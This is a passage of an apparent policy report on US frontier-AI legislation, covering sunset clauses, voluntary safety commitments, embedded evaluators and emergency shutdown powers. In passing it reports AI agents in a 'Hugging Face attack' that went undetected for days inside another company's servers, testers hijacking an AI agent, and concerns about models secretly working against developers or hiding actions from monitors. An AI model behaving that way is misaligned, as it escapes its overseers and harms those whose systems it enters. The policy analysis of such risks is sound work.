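A *sunset clause* ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This makes the legislature decide again, whereas the adaptive rules in the last section let an agency or a test result change what a law requires.

To repeal an ordinary federal statute, opponents need a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the President's signature. If the statute has a sunset clause, its supporters need all of that to renew it, and it expires if they fail. Forty-one senators can block the renewal, as can a veto or sometimes one committee chairman who refuses to move the bill.

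A sunset clause makes a law lapse unless legislators vote to renew it, but it doesn't require them to base that vote on evidence. Dickinson and Frazier think the clause "flips the burden of proof", so that legislators need evidence to renew a rule. A conscientious legislature would apply that standard, but members can also renew a law that failed or drop one that worked, for reasons unrelated to its results.

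The legal scholar Jacob Gersen made the best-known case for laws with an expiry date in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). Legislators who face a newly recognised risk know little at first but learn more later, so an expiry date lets them decide again with better information and limits the harm from an early mistake. He thought temporary legislation should be the normal choice for risks of this kind.

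*Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (Sofia Ranchordás, 2014) also discusses experimental laws, which apply for a limited time to part of a country or population so that legislators can compare that part with the rest. This would be hard to do for frontier AI. The United States has about five large developers, all selling nationwide, and exempting two of them would reveal little about the law's effect on the other three. Congress would mostly have to compare the years before and after the law took effect, when the technology would also have changed.

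### Whether the promised reviews happen

In *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, Frazier supports sunset clauses but admits they often disappoint. Sponsors win over opponents by promising a review. Then the political mood changes or the evaluation leaves out something important, and the temporary law becomes permanent. He doesn't say how often this happens.

His figures cover agencies' reviews of their own rules. Between 2001 and 2006, nine federal agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations and changed very few. In a later study of hundreds of reviews, 22 agencies revised, clarified or removed text 90% of the time. Those agencies may have chosen to review rules they already wanted to change. Even so, the contrast suggests that a duty to review achieves little unless the officials in charge care about the outcome.

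Congress has a mixed record with expiry dates. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress extended them briefly and then made fourteen permanent. It kept renewing the other two until they lapsed in March 2020. The 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004, after ten years. In a study for the Justice Department that year, the criminologist Christopher Koper found it was still too early to judge the ban's effect on gun crime. Three years may likewise be too short to judge the effect of an AI law.

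### The three-year terms in the Great American AI Act

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, in June 2026. Its disclosure duties, audit duties and freeze on state laws would all expire three years after enactment unless Congress renewed them, as Broadband Breakfast also reported in *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The statutory basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that would license auditors and receive incident reports, would expire on the same day.

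The whistleblower protections have no expiry date. But they cover people who report violations of federal AI law, and there would be far fewer possible violations to report once the other duties lapsed.

Trahan told Hendrix that the sunset on preemption was a "forcing function". She wanted to avoid another Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, because Congress never had to re-examine it. If the draft had passed by the end of 2026, as she assumed it would, preemption would have expired in December 2029.

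Three years is much shorter than it looks, because most of the duties start late.

| Part of the draft | Starts, in months after enactment | Months left before expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption of state laws | 0 | 36 |
| Incident reports to CAISI | 6 | 30 |
| Published safety frameworks | 12 | 24 |
| Audit reports, if licensing rules take 4 months | 15 | 21 |
| Audit reports, if licensing rules take 12 months | 23 | 13 |
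| Audit reports, if licensing rules take 24 months | 35 | 1 |
| Audit reports, if licensing rules take 48 months | Never | 0 |

The audit rows assume that CAISI's director takes office in month five, the latest the draft allows. They also assume that licensing takes three months once the rules are final, and that a first audit takes three more. The draft requires large developers to hire a licensed auditor within a year but sets no deadline for the licensing rules. In the Government Accountability Office's sample, the fastest federal rule took about a year and the average was four years. Rules can also be late when there is a deadline. Frazier notes that California's privacy agency missed its statutory dates, and a court then delayed enforcement of the rules.

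A one-year rulemaking would leave time for three rounds of audits, or fifteen total audits if the law covered five developers. A firm licensed in month 20 could expect sixteen months of business before the market might disappear. Few firms would hire scarce AI specialists on those terms, so the expiry date could cause a shortage of auditors.

Transparency reports on new models would be due from the start. But their risk sections depend on assessments made under a safety framework, which a developer would not need to have for another year.

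Funding is also uncertain. The draft authorises $100 million a year for CAISI, whose current budget is $15 million according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money in separate spending bills.

Congress would also have little evidence when it voted on renewal. CAISI's director would have to report to Congress by 1 January each year from 2028. For a law passed in December 2026, the first report could cover about half a year of incidents and no audits. Only the second, due in January 2029, would cover a full year, because the third would be due a few weeks after the law expired. The reports would have to identify gaps in the director's powers and recommend new definitions, but nobody would have to say whether the duties had reduced any risk.

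### Why it matters which part expires

A sunset clause also affects who gains if Congress does nothing.

| What expires | If Congress does not act | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Duties and preemption together | No federal duties; states can regulate again | Supporters of state laws |
| Preemption only | Federal duties continue; states can add to them | Supporters of stricter rules |
| Federal duties only | No federal duties; states still cannot regulate | Developers that want neither |

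If both parts expire together, companies that want a single national rulebook have a reason to support renewal. State laws such as SB 53 would probably become enforceable again, because preemption normally suspends a state statute without repealing it. But the draft bars states from letting such laws "continue in effect", so a developer might argue that California would have to pass SB 53 again. California would also need staff ready to enforce it.

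The worst case is that the federal duties expire but preemption does not. Nothing would then replace the state laws that had been preempted, and opponents of regulation could keep it that way by blocking a renewal. Trahan has called preemption without a meaningful federal standard "a moratorium".

A similar gap can open when a federal law first takes effect. In June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a federal law that would copy the state frontier laws and then displace them. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, analysed the plan line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). She warned that Congress can preempt state laws immediately, while the evaluation methods and certified assessors the plan relies on may take years to develop. State laws could therefore be gone before their federal replacement works. She considers published disclosures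 the easiest part to set up quickly, because California, the EU and the companies already have templates.

The June draft has the same problem Khan described in OpenAI's plan. It doesn't delay preemption, so most of SB 53 would stop applying on enactment. Developers would then have no federal channel for incident reports for up to six months and no duty to publish a federal safety framework for up to a year. Khan also points to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident after four years. At that pace, a three-year law would expire before its coverage was settled.

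The FRONTIER Act dropped the expiry date on preemption. It can also be criticized for not tying preemption to the federal duties. If the licensing rules were late, a court struck down the audit requirement, or a later Congress repealed it, states could still be unable to require their own audits. The revised outline Trahan published in November would reduce this danger by letting stricter state laws stand.

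A more direct solution is for federal law to override each state duty only while a matching federal duty is in force. Dickinson and Frazier suggest *sunrise clauses*, which delay a law until the regulator can enforce it. They would apply these clauses to the duties, but an understaffed agency could then postpone oversight indefinitely. A sunrise clause on preemption would give developers a reason to want the federal rules finished.

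### The cybersecurity law that lapsed twice

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust suits, when they share information about cyber threats with the government or each other. Congress gave it a ten-year term. It expired on 30 September 2025 despite support from both parties and was out of force during that autumn's government shutdown. It lapsed again in early 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), before Congress extended it to 30 September and then into December.

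The main obstacle has been Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate Homeland Security Committee. He won't support a long renewal without an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, which is a separate issue from whether companies should share technical data about hackers. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that the committee's House counterpart unanimously approved a renewal to 2035, but the bill has not reached the House floor.

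The damage so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, who leads an association of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting, and that the argument had distracted people from other cybersecurity policy. He would like Congress to update the law for AI, for instance by defining *distillation attacks*, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. Congress has not made such an update, more than a year after the original expiry date.

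Frontier disclosure would be more vulnerable to an expiry date than cybersecurity sharing is. The 2015 cybersecurity law protects companies that choose to share information, and many of them have their own reasons to continue during a lapse. A disclosure law requires developers to report information that some would rather keep private, and a lapse would remove that requirement. A disclosure law would also have weaker allies. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations are lobbying for the cybersecurity law. Even they have not yet won a long renewal.

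Their best hope is the annual defence bill. The House version would extend the law to 2035 and add definitions for AI, but a Senate vote to begin debate on its own version failed 50 to 46 in July. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported in early November that a stopgap measure kept the protections in place until 11 December. The cybersecurity law will lapse a third time unless Congress acts by then. Government funding runs out at the same time, and Connecticut Public's *For CT Dems, avoiding shutdown not the only priority in lame-duck Congress* (2026) reported on 30 November that lawmakers had three working weeks left for that and everything else. The draft Great American AI Act, which set three-year limits on its own duties, would also have renewed the cybersecurity law to 2035, according to the Office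 of Rep. Lori Trahan.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, expired in June 2026. Existing court orders allow collection to continue until 17 March 2027, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* A frontier AI law could similarly keep incident reporting in force for a year after the law expires.

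The usual weakness of renewals is that they can extend a law without the review its expiry date was meant to prompt. The newsletter also describes this risk for Section 702, which supporters want to attach to a larger bill. Reform groups object that Congress would then never vote separately on whether to require warrants.

### When an expiry date is worth the risk

An expiry date helps most when legislators would be slow to repeal an unnecessary law. In the earlier worked example, a disclosure law that cost 1 unit a year was worth only 11.8 if legislators took nine more years to repeal it after finding it unnecessary. If the law instead expires after three years unless it is still needed, its value rises to 17.4. Passing it now is then better than waiting a year if the capability has more than a 12% chance of arriving in that year, compared with 40% without the expiry date.

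The gain of 5.6 must be weighed against the chance of losing a law that is still needed. In the example, a law that applied in time was worth 20, so if the danger is real, the expiry date is worth having only if the chance that the law lapses and the danger arrives afterwards is below 28% (5.6 ÷ 20). Someone who thinks a real danger has a 40% chance of arriving after the three years could accept up to a 70% chance that Congress fails to renew the law, but only about 31% if they think the chance of a late arrival is 90%.

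People with short timelines have good reason to accept an expiry date if it gets a disclosure law passed sooner, because the law would be in force during the years that worry them most. Under the June draft, incident reports could begin within six months. The same expiry date works poorly for audits, which might barely have started by then. Counting the audit term from the first licence would fix this. Even a six-year term from enactment would leave 49 months of audit reports after a one-year rulemaking, compared with 13 under the draft.

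If timelines are longer, the problem is that the law must be renewed repeatedly. The expert panel's median date for AGI, if it comes this century, is 2050. A law passed in December 2026 with three-year terms would need seven renewals to last until the end of 2050. If each renewal had a 90% chance of passing on time, the law would have a 48% chance of lasting that long without a lapse.

The calculation for short timelines also treats the danger as a single event, after which nobody needs the law. Clark forecasts that an AI will probably have trained its own successor by the end of 2028. If so, a law that expired in December 2029 would lapse just when outsiders most needed to know what such systems were doing inside the companies. The president who takes office in January 2029 and the House elected in November 2028 would have to agree to renew it. If they failed to and preemption had no expiry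 date, California could not bring SB 53 back.

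## Voluntary commitments while legislation is pending

A company can make a promise in a day, while even a temporary law protects no one until it passes. On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman matched a pledge by Anthropic's Dario Amodei to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. About five weeks later, METR researchers had laptops, office space and internal tools at Anthropic, according to Elbadil's Arabic-language report *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*.

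A company can make a voluntary commitment quickly because few people have to agree to it. The company can also leave awkward details for later, such as who chooses the evaluators and what they may publish. But it can withdraw the commitment just as quickly, and legislators may stop working on a law if they think companies are already dealing with the problem.

### Why companies keep promises that nobody can enforce

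Companies keep voluntary commitments partly to avoid embarrassment, and that pressure works inside a company as well as outside. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026) describes how Anthropic made its models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The work needed cooperation from researchers, product teams, customer staff and business partners, many of whom had other priorities. Because Anthropic had publicly committed to the goal, people could insist on it. Karnofsky later led the rewriting of that policy, so he is not a neutral source, but he is specific about how the commitment changed people's work.

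Companies' voluntary commitments also depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one, and Altman responded to Amodei's pledge almost immediately. The same pressure can lower standards if a leading company backs away from its commitments.

Companies also make promises to avoid something worse. OpenAI named its outside evaluators in November 2026, around the time California sued it over what the Attorney General called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the evaluations to the accord it had signed at the White House in September.

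Consumer-protection law gives promises some legal backing. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, and it has long treated a broken privacy promise as deception. It put Facebook under an order for that reason in 2012, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. A safety promise would be harder to enforce, because the FTC would have to show that the statement mattered to customers, and a promise that a company made sincerely and later withdrew may not have been deceptive. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI companies.

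### The promises of 2023 and 2024

| Commitment | Who made it | Deadline | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, later 16 | At once, until regulation covers the same issues | None |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, September 2023 | Anthropic | Before a model reaches each danger level | Little at first |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 20 companies | Safety frameworks by February 2025 | None |
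| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | None reported | The evaluators |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | 6 companies | None reported | An auditor or evaluator for each company |

The 2023 White House commitments covered eight subjects, including testing by outsiders, protection of model weights and public reporting of what models can do. The July text applied only to models more powerful than anything then on the market, so it did not cover a new model that only matched GPT-4. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own best model.

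Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator supported by enough evidence. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024.

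Companies scored worst on the security of model weights, averaging 17%. That is about 8 of a possible 48 points across 16 companies and three indicators, and 11 companies scored zero. This doesn't prove that their security was poor, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had published, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defences. Some of the 16 also develop few models of their own. The study measures how much the public could verify, which was about half overall.

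The promise of outside testing did lead to some useful work. OpenAI let government testers examine ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, although no law required it to. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the testers found two previously unknown security flaws. By combining these with a trick that hijacks the AI, they could take control of a session in about half of their attempts.

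Other promises were too vague to settle disputes over whether they had been kept, even when insiders complained. OpenAI had pledged a fifth of its computing power to safety, and Jan Leike, a former safety researcher there, said it had not kept the pledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported in August 2024 that Altman had since repeated it. Outsiders could not tell who was right without records of OpenAI's computing use.

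At Seoul in May 2024, companies made more demanding commitments. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to publish a framework explaining how they would stay below them, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had published no framework by late 2025, including all three Chinese signatories it names, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI.

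Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores were low. They accept that this may be natural in a young field, but they found many commitments so vague that a reader could not predict what the company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Wang and colleagues had asked whether companies could show that they had kept their promises, which is impossible when it is unclear what keeping them would involve.

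### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first of these frameworks and the model for many others. The original version, from September 2023, used if-then rules. For example, if a model became capable enough to help make dangerous weapons, Anthropic had to have stronger safeguards ready. If its safeguards fell behind, the company would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

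Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that promise. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone", as Futurism reported.

The main reason was competition. Anthropic argues in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest safeguards set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits in the policy that this had not yet happened.

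Anthropic (2026) also found its danger levels much harder to measure than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle this, partly because better models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a danger level would persuade governments to act, but uncertain results were unlikely to do that. It added that government action on AI safety had "moved slowly".

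Some of the later safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve. Karnofsky thought that within two years Anthropic's models might be capable enough to require protecting their weights from the best state-backed hackers. He saw no way to do that in time without stopping development, possibly for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were still below the threshold, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments. Laws with automatic triggers create the same pressure.

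In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi accepts much of this but thinks Anthropic broke its word. The policy had always allowed revisions, and from its second version it let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a danger level without equivalent safeguards. But employees had described the policy as binding. One, Evan Hubinger, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy would keep the company from backing out later. He thinks the old promise was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for having made it.

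Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic gave the impression of a firm commitment. He would have designed a much less ambitious policy had he known how people would treat changes to it.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, disliked the change at first but came to see it more favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so they preferred an honest policy to one that it would abandon under pressure. They also liked the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months and which cover some models it uses only internally. But Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They worry that other companies will weaken their commitments too, without adding the extra reporting. They also argue that if no company can be careful alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds all of them.

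Version 3.0 still promises to delay a highly capable model in two cases. Anthropic will wait for strong safeguards if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safeguards. Neither promise applies in a close race where one competitor lacks strong safeguards. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that case, which is probably also the most likely one.

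The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the commitments Anthropic made in Seoul, where it promised not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. The promise has no exception for a race between developers. But the Seoul commitments created no body to rule on breaches, so the question has had no practical consequence. Anthropic revised the policy again within six weeks, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April.

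### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The Hugging Face attack made self-assessment harder to defend. The investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. An evaluator who works inside a company for months can follow a training run as it happens and ask staff why they made a decision.

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which it would pay directly and with which it already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

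Anthropic's agreement with METR answers that objection better. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, an Italian news report, says six METR staff will have similar access to Anthropic's own risk team, except to user data, legal matters and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can ask for redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and METR may tell readers that something is missing. Anthropic still has a good deal of control, as its heavy redactions to METR's report on faster AI research showed.

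The team's small size is another limit. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell replies that banks get whole teams with decades of practice, and that six people will struggle just to read what Anthropic produces.

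OpenAI took nine weeks to reach agreements with four evaluators, and the terms are narrower.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first |
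| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but says it falls well short of Altman's pledge. The evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI makes the final decision on much of what the evaluators are investigating and gives each evaluator different terms.

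There was also a dispute about whether staff could speak freely. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI denies, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whichever account is right, evaluators who depend on interviews will learn less if employees are afraid to talk.

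The White House Accord on Super Intelligence extended the idea to Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI on 29 September. The two-page accord describes four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that President Trump called it morally binding, though it creates no legal duty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. A company could therefore satisfy the wording with a superficial investigation.

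Better access would not solve every problem. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Stanford researcher Anka Reuel, who says evaluations become less accurate as they move from a single model to many agents working together. The Hugging Face attack, for example, involved hundreds of agents.

### How promises become duties

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which some companies were already doing voluntarily. Anthropic published a framework in 2023, competitors wrote their own, and the Seoul signatories promised to do the same. New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice drew on the same frameworks. SB 53 took effect 27 months after Anthropic published its first policy, and until then the frameworks were only voluntary.

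Karnofsky thinks legislators find it much easier to require what companies already do, because they care a great deal about not slowing the industry down. He doesn't think any law is close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. The Seoul signatories promised to publish frameworks and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all, but of these two promises California made only publication a legal requirement.

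Once a framework falls under SB 53, the state can penalise a large developer for not following it or for making a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance. Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt. But the Act would not have stopped Anthropic from weakening its commitments, since it lets developers weaken their frameworks if they do so openly.

Anthropic also keeps its legal promises in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Other companies have the same reason to put cautious wording in the document that the state can enforce and bolder wording elsewhere. SB 53 slightly reduces this incentive because it also forbids developers from making materially false statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk. California could sue Anthropic for falsely stating in a Risk Report that it monitored all internal use of a model,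 but probably not for missing a goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic describes as non-binding.

Embedded evaluation could become law in the same way. The accord, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If legislators copy existing practice, the choice between Anthropic's terms with METR and OpenAI's with Transluce will matter a great deal.

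### Whether promises bring a law closer

In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Paul Christiano (2023) wrote that good responsible scaling policies could greatly reduce risk but were no substitute for regulation, because some companies would not adopt them and oversight would be weak. Both predictions have held up. The history of SB 53 supports the more hopeful claim that voluntary commitments make it easier to pass a law, because companies already had frameworks when the bill passed. The 2023 commitments also outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor revoked.

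Most of the evidence that voluntary commitments reduce pressure for a law comes from Washington. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would let it continue. But his administration had been fighting state AI laws since December 2025, so the accord probably gave him an argument for a position he already held. The accord did not visibly slow supporters of a law. In November, California recommended mandatory standards and Trahan proposed a stricter federal bill.

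Anthropic's retreat could make legislators more or less willing to regulate. Karnofsky imagines one regulator concluding that companies' statements about safety mean little and another concluding that safety can't be left to companies, and he thinks both would be mostly right.

A rough calculation shows how much protection a promise must give to justify delaying a law. Suppose a law would apply from January 2028, but a promise made now persuades legislators to wait until January 2029. The promise gives partial protection in both 2027 and 2028, while the law would have given full protection in 2028 alone. Each year carries about 30 points of probability on Clark's forecast and under two on the expert panel's. Since the two years are equally risky on either forecast, the promise must give at least half as much protection per year as the law. If it delays the law by only six months, a third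 is enough. These thresholds are the same on both forecasts, although more is at stake if timelines are short.

A promise to publish a safety framework might be worth up to half as much as a disclosure law, since even under SB 53 the company writes its own framework. A promise to pause could be worth more than any disclosure law, but only if the company keeps it when a pause becomes expensive. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause after 29 months, before it had led to a pause.

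## Emergency powers and lawmaking after an incident

Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause because no official had the power to hold the company to it. A legislature can create such a power in advance by passing a statute that describes a danger in general terms and lets an official who finds that the danger exists order a company to stop. This way, lawmakers don't have to predict which capability will arrive, or when.

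The Federal Aviation Administration has this kind of power over aircraft. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX by emergency order on 13 March 2019, three days after a crash in Ethiopia. But another 737 MAX had crashed off Indonesia the previous October, and the agency had let the planes keep flying. An emergency power saves the time it takes to pass a law, but officials still need enough information to act and the willingness to do so.

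### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte introduced it in the US House of Representatives, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm threshold is the same as in SB 53, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage, but the harm need not have happened yet.

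An order could cover a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could order something milder than a shutdown, such as cutting off one group of customers or requiring particular safeguards. Unless the order provides otherwise, it would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its output.

The process has three steps:

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination of danger. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time. The order lasts up to 45 days.
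2. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to request a hearing within the department. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. **Final order.** The Secretary must set out the facts and reasons in writing. The order lasts 90 days and is renewable any number of times, with a new finding each time.

If a developer waits until day 10 to request a hearing, the decision may come as late as day 40, which leaves the Secretary five days to issue a final order. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in effect and can't issue a second provisional order on the same facts, so missing that window would rule out a final order based on those facts.

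No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on a claim that Section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A Secretary could therefore stop a model for 45 days and let the order lapse without having to defend it in court against any other claim. The July summary of the bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the court review but omits this restriction. The Secretary would have to send Congress a copy of the provisional order within three days, but the publication requirement would cover only final orders.

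Trahan's revised outline of 19 November may change some of this once she releases the full text.

### What the Secretary would know

Section 8 has no delayed start, so the Secretary could issue orders from the day the bill became law, though most of the information would come later.

| Source | Developers covered | When it arrives | Earliest months after enactment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | Up to 6 |
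| Summary of risks from internal use | Large | Normally every 3 months | Up to 6 |
| Referral by a licensed verification organisation | Very large | Within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Up to 21 |

The last row assumes that officials finish the licensing rules on time, in month six, and license the first organisation three months later. The largest developers would then have a year to hire a licensed organisation.

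The incident reports would be more useful than SB 53's, because a loss of control would have to be reported even if nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face attack would probably have been reportable. But the agents went undetected for days, and the 72-hour reporting period would not have started until OpenAI had reason to believe that something had happened.

Incident reports would go to the new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would have to review them but would not be required to pass them on. Only the verification organisations would have to alert the Secretary directly. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of a very large developer after an incident, but neither official could subpoena documents or witnesses.

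The new office may also be weak, as the LessWrong critique *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues. The bill has the Secretary appoint the Under Secretary and provides no general funding. It allows fees, but only to cover the cost of registering developers.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a rival bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day, 23 July. It would require companies to be able to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so.

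| | FRONTIER Act, Section 8 | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| What allows it | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred |
| Models used only internally | Covered | Not covered |
| Length of order | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 | No set limit |
| Review by the department | Within 30 days | Within 5 days |
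| Review by a court | After a final order | Available at once |
| Subpoena power | No | Yes |
| Maximum daily penalty for disobeying | $10 million per violation | $20 million |

The Kill Switch Act sets a much lower threshold for harm. Unintended conduct that kills 10 people or does $100 million of damage is enough, and a system that hides its actions from a monitoring mechanism qualifies even if no one is hurt. But the department can act only after one of these things has happened.

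The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have applied to that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing" and systems that a company doesn't offer to others, while the attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model. Lieu could reply that the agents were no longer in a test once they were inside another company's servers, and that GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, was on sale.

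The revenue rule might have excluded that model too. Read literally, the rule covers a company only if the system in question earned it $500 million in the previous calendar year. GPT-5.6 Sol was released in July 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025. The department could probably correct this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions within 90 days of enactment.

Timing helps explain the poor fit. The House's drafting office printed the bill's text on 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The incident gave the sponsors a reason to introduce the bill, but they had written it for other dangers.

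The bill has since stayed in the Homeland Security Committee, although House Democrats elected Lieu to their leadership in November and he wants it passed before this Congress ends. Crowell & Moring reports bipartisan interest in mandatory kill switches.

### What moved after the attack, and what didn't

| Response | Date | Days after OpenAI's disclosure | New duty on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
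| Two federal bills introduced | 23 July 2026 | 2 | None |
| Newsom's order to state agencies | 18 September 2026 | 59 | None |
| California's recommendations | 18 November 2026 | 120 | None |
| California law from a special session ending 31 December | 1 April 2027 | 254 | Yes, if passed |
| Ordinary California law passed in 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 529 | Yes, if passed |

California's officials worked quickly, and the state published their recommendations on 18 November, two days after the deadline in Newsom's order. A governor can set such a deadline alone, but outside a declared emergency he can't impose new duties on companies without a statute. The Legislature would therefore have to enact the mandatory standards, wider incident reporting and shutdown power that officials recommended.

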